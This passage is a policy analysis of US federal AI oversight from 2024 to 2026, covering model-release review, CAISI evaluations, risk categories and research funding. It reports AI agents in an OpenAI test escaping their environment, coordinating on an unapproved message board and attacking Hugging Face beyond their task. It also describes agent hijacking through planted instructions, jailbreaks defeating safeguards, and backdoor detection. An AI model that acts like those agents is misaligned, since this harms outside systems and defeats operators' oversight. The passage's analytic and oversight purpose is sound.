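The order contains no score that a model needs for release, although Conner starts from the claim that officials set the standard a model must meet. The NSA's benchmark determines which models qualify for review. In practice, officials may have applied an informal standard, because Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, and OpenAI changed something before the launch. Without knowing what it changed, nobody outside can tell whether officials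 insisted on it.

Conner's claim that officials decide who gets a model early is his best supported. Altman described approval of individual customers, which goes well beyond the order's language about companies and officials selecting partners together. Conner worries that, with no public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but he is right that outsiders would have trouble finding out.

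He also says that officials decide when the public gets a model. The release of GPT-5.6 fits that claim, since OpenAI waited while CAISI tested the model and launched it after receiving what the company called a green light. The White House's denial is accurate about the law, because OpenAI could have released the model on June 26 without breaking any rule, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI thought it had been given permission.

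Conner attributes companies' compliance to the "implicit threat" of export controls, which is plausible but hard to prove. Axios reported that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches much the same conclusion as Conner. Its author argued in early June that the order really created an involuntary preapproval system, and the paper says events proved this correct. The prediction was good, but the controls on Anthropic came from export law, which Commerce could have used even if Trump had never signed the order.

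No licensing rule exists in the strict sense, but the comparison with licensing shows what companies lose when officials get a similar result informally.

| | A typical licensing law | GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without permission | Illegal | Legal, with a risk of export controls |
| Criteria | Public | Unknown |
| Time limit for officials | Usually fixed | None; the wide release came 13 days after the preview |
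| Appeal | Usually available | Nothing to appeal, since officially nobody had decided anything |

On most of these points a developer would be better off with a license. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," in remarks reported by PYMNTS, and blamed officials for not hiring the necessary experts in advance. The administration's best defense is that it had no procedure ready for a new kind of model, and that a 13-day delay to check it was acceptable. That defense worked in June but became weaker in August, once the administration had a procedure and chose to keep it secret.

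Conner wants the government to have some power over model releases. He thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he asks Congress to give the government temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

### Or a bargain

Just Security's essay argues instead that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit system because Trump invoked no statute, so the administration needed the companies' cooperation and had to offer them something in return.

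On this account, the leading developers get a role in writing the rules. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions nobody else. Large companies can become trusted partners, draw on the government's authority and make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. The order sets no end to the period of early access, so a few companies and agencies could in theory keep a model to themselves indefinitely. The essay cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised clients to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of being chosen.

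The essay was written soon after the signing, and some later events fit it well. Three of the largest developers edited the draft framework, and the rules remained hidden from anyone not invited. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

The events of June do not fit well with the idea of a bargain that benefits insiders. The government held back products from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most obvious insiders, and Anthropic lost all sales of two models for more than two weeks. If this was a bargain, the companies had little power to enforce their side of it. A small developer with an ordinary model faced no delay.

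The two accounts probably describe different stages. In June, when officials had no framework, they pressured companies. They then invited the same companies to help write one. A developer can resent a review and still prefer rules it helped draft, particularly if its competitors cannot read them.

### The cryptography notice

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes flaws in the underlying mathematics that "have always existed." The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, but said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are meant to withstand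 quantum computers.

The government had made its own announcements three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), an NSA notice described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Because the details were secret, readers could not tell how far the two assessments differed.

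No known law required the companies to come forward. If Biden's 2023 reporting duty had still been in force, it would probably have required them to give the government some information, but less than they gave.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies have not said how much computing these models used, but leading models of late 2026 could well exceed that figure. If so, the companies would have had to report the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. It would be hard to convince an official that this excludes weaknesses in mathematics. Such a weakness is arguably not a software flaw, because a program can carry out a broken algorithm perfectly, but breaking the algorithm exposes every program that relies on it. Commerce could also have asked about such weaknesses even if the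 testing requirement did not cover them.

But the duty was to report what a model could do, not everything it had discovered. A company might have satisfied it by reporting that its model had found new weaknesses in widely used cryptography, without explaining them. The government needs those details to decide which systems to replace first.

Reporting under the duty would also have been slower than a voluntary call to the right agency. Under the quarterly schedule that Commerce proposed in 2024, a company might not have reported a late July discovery until it answered questions following its October notice, perhaps in mid-November. The report would have gone to Commerce's export control bureau, which would then have had to bring in the NSA.

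This is the best evidence so far for the voluntary approach, though it comes from an unusually easy case. Both companies depend on the same cryptography as everyone else and are now hurrying to replace it in their own systems by mid-2027. Neither had built the flawed algorithms, so they could report the flaws without admitting fault.

A company has much less reason to volunteer bad news about its own model. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings were based on red-team results and the models were above the threshold, the 2023 duty would have required OpenAI to report those results.

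## Security and safety: which risks the government tested for

The White House worried about Mythos and GPT-5.6 because they were good at hacking. Officials had earlier named many other dangers, including weapons, deception, unfair hiring, fraud and lost jobs in President Biden's 2023 order. The government's published tests covered far fewer risks. In seven evaluations between November 2024 and September 2026, the Commerce Department's AI center measured hacking ability every time and some form of biological risk three times, but never tested for loss of control.

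### What the two words mean

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, under the 2023 order, to AI security, under President Trump's June 2026 order. It gives aligning a model with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. Roughly, a security failure involves an adversary, such as a thief who copies a model's weights, while a safety failure can happen without one, as when a medical chatbot gives an honest patient the wrong dose.

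Officials use both words more loosely than that. Under Biden, "safety" included deliberate misuse, so the AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested for hacking and biological risks from the beginning. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "security" in two senses. It describes its mission as measuring and improving the security of AI systems, but it also tests whether those systems endanger national security. The first kind of security doesn't guarantee the second, since a model with perfectly guarded weights could still help a customer design a nerve agent.

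Harms are easier to distinguish when sorted by how they come about. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to do damage. In a malfunction, the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Most malfunctions are ordinary errors, such as an invented court case in a lawyer's brief. Loss of control is an extreme malfunction in which the model also evades correction. Other harms spread across society without misuse or malfunction. For example, a translation model that does exactly what its buyers want can still put thousands of translators out of work.

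NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) makes some of the same distinctions, separating attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (Federal documents have used "SI," for "super intelligence," since Trump made it the official term.) The workshop, which more than 400 people attended in May 2026, dealt with incidents and so left out slow changes such as lost jobs.

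Some risks are hard to classify. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email telling the agent to forward its user's passwords. This looks like a malfunction because the agent acts against its user's wishes, but CAISI treats it as a security problem because an outsider caused it. A hiring model that wrongly rejects a qualified woman has also malfunctioned, but if most large employers buy the same model, she may be unable to find work anywhere, and the harm goes well beyond one faulty decision.

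### Four lists of risks

The table compares what four documents told officials to look for or act on. The 2024 column covers only the memorandum's testing tasks and guidance for developers.

| Risk | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum | CAISI's 2025 mission | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
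| Loss of control | Yes, as evasion of human oversight | Yes, under "system autonomy" | Not named | No |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes, as appropriate | No | No |
| Harm to workers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fraud against consumers | Yes | Impersonation only | No | Only as a crime to prosecute |
| Foreign influence and hidden functions in adversaries' models | No | No | Yes | No |

Cyberattacks are the only risk that appears in all four columns. Discrimination and harm to workers no longer appear by 2025, and weapons no longer appear by June 2026. The only item added concerns other countries' models.

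These documents serve different purposes, so leaving out a risk does not always mean the same thing. The June order selects models for one kind of review and doesn't stop CAISI from testing a model's knowledge of pathogens under its own mission. The Energy Department had always been mainly responsible for testing models for nuclear risks, which may be why CAISI's mission doesn't mention them.

The government's treatment of deception is harder to explain as a division of labor. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which states the mission under the center's latest name, directs staff to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden function that its maker can trigger later. The center's job would plainly include finding out that a Chinese developer had trained a model to sabotage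 American code, but the mission does not mention an American model that learned to do the same by accident during training.

In the June order, Trump addressed fraud again, this time by telling the Justice Department to prioritize AI-assisted crimes under federal identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud laws. Prosecution helps after someone has used a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, but it does not measure how easily a new model could clone the voice.

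### The parts of the 2023 order that did not use the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies report, but he did not need it for the parts of his executive order on discrimination, workers and consumers, because those were instructions to his own officials. The Federal Register text cites the Constitution and US law in general, and sets out eight principles, including support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Each of these four has a paragraph as long as the one on safety.

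The order told officials to apply existing laws. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law in cases involving AI. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI, and publish good practices for employers who used AI at work. The president's economic advisers had to report on how AI might affect jobs. The order's concerns therefore included a restaurant chain with a biased hiring model, which the DPA could not reach, but the order created no new duty for the chain.

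The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, so Biden could only encourage the FTC to act. No developer had to report to anyone the results of tests of whether its model treated women fairly.

The reporting duty touched on discrimination in one place, the order's definition of red-teaming as a search for flaws that include "harmful or discriminatory outputs." A company's red-team results could therefore have included tests for bias. Commerce would have had trouble demanding the bias results under the DPA, which covers unfair hiring only if it affects defense production, but a company that ran all its tests together might have sent them anyway.

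Trump ended the instructions on civil rights, workers and consumers on January 20, 2025, in the same sentence that ended the reporting duty. A day later he revoked the 1965 executive order that had barred federal contractors from discriminating by race or sex, which removed much of the basis for the Labor Department's guidance on hiring. Until June 2026, the 2024 memorandum still directed AISI to consider civil rights in its testing, where appropriate, but the subject had been dropped from the center's mission a year earlier.

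The revocation left the underlying statutes in place. A woman rejected for a job by a biased model can still sue the employer under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But she has to find out that a model was involved, which is difficult, and after the revocation no presidential order told officials to look for such problems in advance. The Congressional Research Service notes that a bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain AI models before they are used.

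### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and its British counterpart published two joint evaluations in late 2024. Both institutes had early access to the models for a limited time and gave the developers their findings before release.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. The testers asked the model questions, mostly with another model grading the answers and a person checking them. They also ran it as an agent with software tools and a task, and had scientists watch it work. They tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model should refuse to give.

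US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* used the same approach but did not test safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
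|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% matches the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are small. On the American hacking test, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. But o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.

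The scores are not comparable from one report to the next. In December, the institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Claude and the same three models they had compared Claude with in November. Claude scored 57 percent at improving AI models in November, but the best of these four models scored only 49 percent in December. In the British apprentice-level test, the best score among the four rose from 36 to 46 percent. Either the testers had changed their methods or the scores varied a good deal between runs. Both reports rightly call their findings preliminary.

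In biology, Claude performed about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and usually well below human experts. Access to bioinformatics software raised its score, sometimes above the experts', and also helped o1, especially on DNA and protein sequences. These tests measure skill at useful laboratory work, which only partly overlaps with the skill needed to make a pathogen. The clearest problem was that, in most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the version of Claude's safeguards that AISI tested. The British testers also routinely got around them.

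Neither report has a section on loss of control. The test of improving AI models comes closest, because a model that can build better models could do more damage if it escaped supervision. The 2024 memorandum covered a similar ability. But the test measures only whether a model can do the work, so an obedient model and a deceptive one could both score 57 percent.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

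After AISI became CAISI, it shifted the focus of its published evaluations to Chinese developers. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

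The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack agents built on the models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

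CAISI added a test that AISI's two published evaluations had not included. It counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. This is worth measuring because students and journalists use these models to look up history. Repeating such narratives harms public knowledge, the kind of subject that the center's mission otherwise no longer included. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates." His statement was not neutral, but that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

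In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Then, in a May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concentrated on general ability. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined them with a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

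probability that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means roughly ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

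CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because it had settled on its benchmarks in advance and some of them were not public. However, the combined score is a poor measure of danger because it counts each of the five subjects equally, so a model that got worse at hacking and better at geometry could keep the same total.

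CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more attention to misuse. On a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten attack-building tasks without describing their purpose as malicious.

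GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but unworkable recipe could count the same as a dangerous one. For a model with published weights, all such refusal tests show only the minimum risk, because users can remove the refusals.

Two later assessments dealt with hacking. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real company would be a harder target, but a small one with poor security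 might not be much harder.

CAISI assessed the hacking abilities of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on September 17. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its choice of attacks deserves some caution, but CAISI's earlier results for GLM-5.2 were consistent with these findings.

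### The count

The table is based on the subjects in each evaluation's published summary and leaves out Kimi K2 Thinking. A test counts under biology if it measured a model's skill in biology research or its willingness to answer dangerous questions. General science benchmarks don't count.

| Evaluation | Hacking | Biology | Loss of control | Foreign censorship or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
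| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Every evaluation addressed at least one of the four subjects. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five areas, but four of them, including mathematics, fall outside those subjects. No evaluation measured discrimination or effects on workers.

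The emphasis on misuse therefore began before the center changed its name. Under Biden, AISI's mandate included autonomy and civil rights, but the two evaluations it published covered hacking, biology, engineering and safeguards. AISI had little time and might have gone further if it had lasted longer. The biggest change after 2025 was in whose models the published reports examined.

The seven evaluations are a small share of the more than 40 that CAISI had completed by May 2026, and outsiders cannot sort the rest by subject. Company disclosures suggest a similar emphasis. OpenAI says that CAISI has tested its models for cyber, chemical-biological and "other national security-relevant" abilities. The last category could include loss of control, but no published summary mentions it, which would be odd if CAISI had tested for it regularly.

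The Associated Press overstated the case in November 2026 when it reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research. The reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out after officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop, and NIST's list of its publications continues into November with draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. But all three reports are about Chinese models, and the list shows no evaluation of an American model in its own right since o1 in December 2024. The appendix of a report on a Chinese competitor shows how well Mythos Preview attacks a browser, but CAISI has not published its results for GPT-5.6, which it tested before the public release.

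There are few reports on American models partly because of how CAISI gets access to them. It can freely download a Chinese model with published weights, and the developer has no say in what CAISI publishes, whereas an American company lends an unreleased model by agreement. Funding also limits how much CAISI can test. The AP put its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its staff is small.

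### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, though nobody had told them to. The agents first hacked their way out of their test environment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had asked for the outside investigation, and three researchers spent six days at its offices. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability. About 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's summary of the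 findings, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The break-in was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as federal guidance defines those terms. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A cybersecurity incident threatens a computer system or the information in it, whoever is responsible. One event can easily be both, because a control incident is defined by its source, an AI, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system.

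The agents went beyond their assigned targets and used a channel that nobody had approved, which is the kind of conduct the definition describes. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, but assigning targets for a test does not amount to instructing the agents to go beyond them.

If a criminal had told the same model to break into Hugging Face, it would have been a cybersecurity incident and a case of misuse, but not a control incident. If an agent checking invoices had paid one without permission, it would have caused a control incident without hacking anything. The guidance lists unauthorized payments and movement of machinery as examples outside computer security.

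Whether this was a complete loss of control depends on how the agents would have responded to correction. An agent that stops when someone notices it is much less dangerous than one that copies itself elsewhere to keep going. But hundreds of agents acted outside their limits for days, and the company learned about the attack only after it had happened, so it did not have control during the attack.

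### Which federal instrument would have caught it?

None of the measures in force in July 2026 was likely to cover the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype "not intended for release," and most federal testing at the time was built around releases. CAISI's agreements covered major new models before and after they became public, so OpenAI had no clear reason to submit the prototype. Under the June order, the government's 30 days of early access are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, and the prototype had no such release.

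OpenAI could still have asked the government about the prototype, as the June order allows, but officials did not finish the framework until August 1. Even a finished benchmark would only have measured how well the prototype could hack. OpenAI might have isolated the prototype better after seeing a high score, but the score would not have shown that the agents would organize an attack nobody had requested. Finding that out requires testing what a model does when it has the opportunity.

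Export controls would not have helped. A letter like the one Anthropic received could have kept foreign employees away from the prototype, but the agents were acting on their own. Criminal law is also a poor fit. The main federal hacking statute, one of three laws that the June order directed prosecutors to emphasize, generally requires that someone intended to enter the computer without authorization, but the agents are not legal persons and OpenAI did not intend the break-in.

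Two measures that Trump had revoked come closer to covering this case. Biden's memorandum directed AISI to test whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, which describes the case well. The memorandum lapsed on June 5, three weeks before the period that METR and Redwood examined. Its testing also depended on the company's consent and was aimed at models awaiting release.

The 2023 reporting duty would have had the best chance, because it applied to models in development whether or not the company planned to release them. If the prototype's training had passed 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to report how it protected the model and how well the model had exploited software flaws in the company's tests. A careful official might have asked what kept the model inside its test environment. But under the quarterly schedule Commerce proposed, one notice would have been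 due in April, possibly too early to include the relevant results, and the next on July 15, after the attack. The duty would more likely have prompted questions before the break-in than prevented it.

The agencies' October guidance is the best match, but it came three months late. It applies to training and evaluation, so it covers even a prototype that nobody outside the company will ever use. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to keep agents' communication to intended channels, limit their network access, and build a way to shut them down quickly. They also tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. The guidance also covers near misses, so a message board that an engineer discovered before any attack would have been worth investigating.

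Two of the guidance's three authors are security agencies, which shows that such agencies can address the risk of loss of control when an incident makes the danger concrete. The guidance also includes a practice on notifying the government, but like all its other practices, it is voluntary.

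## Research: what the government asked for and paid for

The Hugging Face break-in showed that developers do not yet know how to make AI agents stay within their instructions. Testing can reveal that problem, but solving it takes research. A government can steer researchers by publishing guidance on good practice, asking them to study particular questions, and paying them. Between 2024 and 2026, US agencies published plenty of guidance and requests, but very little public money can be traced to alignment research.

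Most of the work aimed to test how people could misuse models, protect models from theft and attack, make AI reliable enough for the military, or align AI systems, which means making them pursue what their developers and users intend. These purposes overlap. For example, a method that shows why a model chose a target would help both a general who needs a dependable system and a scientist who suspects the model of hiding something.

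### Guidance on misuse and on agents

The most detailed guidance is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the AI Safety Institute's second draft. It gives developers seven objectives: identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose these practices. Appendices apply the objectives to chemical and biological weapons and to hacking.

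NIST acknowledged how little anyone knew about the misuse of AI models. A model is only one part of most attacks. A poisoner, for example, also needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the poison, so existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the developer does. Companies have trouble imitating a skilled attacker, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. Safeguards often fail when someone rewords a request. To address these gaps, NIST suggested that outside scientists work on better safeguards and ways to measure misuse.

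The draft covers only deliberate misuse. A footnote excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety," so the draft would offer little help to a developer whose model had learned to deceive its operators without an attacker's involvement. NIST quoted the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model in full, including the part on evading human control, but wrote no appendix on that danger. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked for guidance on risks to safety, security and trustworthiness in general, although most of the topics he listed concerned misuse.

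Although the draft had a security purpose, NIST went beyond weapons and included the use of models to make sexual images of children and intimate images of real people without their consent.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until March 15, 2025. By then Trump had revoked the 2023 order, one of the three authorities NIST cited for the draft. The other two, the National AI Initiative Act and Biden's memorandum, were still in force.

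For risks other than misuse, NIST referred developers to its AI Risk Management Framework, a general voluntary guide. Six months later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. Government guidance influences companies largely by giving cautious managers a list of things to check. The plan would shorten that list, though a company can still study whether its hiring model rejects qualified women.

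In February 2026 CAISI, the institute's successor, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative with other agencies to cover security, identity and interoperability, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). Identity matters because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and whether the owner approved the payment. Records of identity and approval would also help investigators trace an agent that had acted without anyone's approval, so work on security can make alignment failures easier to find.

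The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA directly covered such failures, but not the harder research problem of how to train an agent that would not need containing.

### Requests to researchers

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden told eight departments and agencies to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness." The work could include interpretability, which means explaining a model's behavior from its inner workings, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification. It could also include privacy, civil liberties, how people work with AI, and the effects of labeling AI-made images. He separately told the same agencies to make AI systems and their controls more secure, robust and reliable.

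This was the broadest research request of the period. It was also easy to satisfy, because Biden set no funding amount or deadline and told agencies to act "as appropriate." An agency already paying for an interpretability project could have cited it and done nothing new. Neither instruction mentioned deception or alignment by name, though both were broad enough to include them.

Biden's instructions on biology were more specific. By June 21, 2025, agencies developing AI on biological or chemical data had to support work on biosecurity, including software that checks orders for synthetic DNA, screening of orders sent to automated laboratories, and medical countermeasures. Trump's Action Plan kept this aim and recommended stricter rules for buying synthetic DNA. Every institution receiving federal research money would have to use suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer, and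 this requirement would be enforced instead of relying on a promise to comply.

The Action Plan also contains the Trump administration's clearest request for research related to alignment. The White House wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine. It also wanted those subjects in the next national plan for AI research, and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

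The AI Action Plan is not an executive order and only recommends actions, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*. DARPA and NSF took more than ten months to follow this recommendation. On June 1, 2026, they announced AI Forge, a research forum for universities, and released a report describing 15 research challenges, according to Griffin's *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (2026). They asked universities to describe their expertise, computers and national security partnerships by June 22. Only US universities, including military academies, could respond, and each could send one response, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*.

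The next day, Trump signed his order on the review of frontier models. In the Federal Register text, its only clause on research funding gave the White House budget director 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programs had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection." The phrase is more likely to mean using AI to find flaws in software than finding flaws in AI, because the surrounding clauses are about defending computer systems.

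On that reading, the government wanted to fund the same ability that it treats as a warning sign in its classified benchmark. This makes some sense because the ability helps defenders as well as attackers. But the grants would mainly protect other people's software, and would do little to prevent the theft of a model's weights or to make the model obey its operators.

### What the budgets show

NIST's spending on AI is the easiest to trace. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025, $56 million in 2026 and a request for $73 million in 2027. AI was the only program NIST proposed to expand, and the whole increase would go to CAISI.

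The submission would raise the center's funding by $16 million, to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the total at $28 million, apparently because of an inflation adjustment.

Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." That purpose is political and fits none of the four categories. Neither part is specifically for alignment research, which CAISI's British counterpart funds under that name.

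The hiring plan had the same emphasis. NIST wanted 34 more positions, including five evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST didn't assign anyone to alignment in its submission, though a research scientist might well work on it. NIST also proposed to judge CAISI by the number of evaluation reports it published. The target for 2027 was eight with the extra money, or four without it. Two months after this proposal, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its results, which conflicted with the target.

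Congress had not settled the request by early December 2026. The House's draft budget gave NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the administration wanted, according to Gates and Szakal, but their figures do not show how much was for AI. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations had asked the House for more. Though concerned about safety, they evidently thought competition was the better argument, and said that NIST's work on interpretability, testing and security was vital to keeping the country's technological edge.

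AI Forge will pay between $750,000 and $3 million for each project, according to Griffin. If DARPA and NSF funded one project for each of the 15 challenges, they would spend between $11 million and $45 million. The higher figure would be about four times CAISI's 2026 budget, but small compared with what a leading developer spends on computing. In late August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects.

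DARPA also pays for work on reliability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes an effort to combine machine learning with explicit rule-based reasoning. Its examples include military planning, medical decisions and supply chains. A planner built this way might recommend a route and show which rule excluded the alternatives, so an officer could check the reasoning.

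Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, notes that DARPA, NSF, the Energy Department and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, had each already funded parts of AI Forge's agenda. IARPA's TrojAI program, for example, funded security research on detecting backdoors that someone had planted in a model. The resulting tools might also help find behavior that a model learned by accident.

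NSF's largest announced sums are for AI research in general. It committed $100 million to five AI institutes and a hub that coordinates them, for subjects from new materials to science education (NSF). It also committed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million (NSF). Open models are useful to alignment researchers, who often need a model's weights and training data to study how it works, but nobody can say in advance how much of the $75 million will support alignment research.

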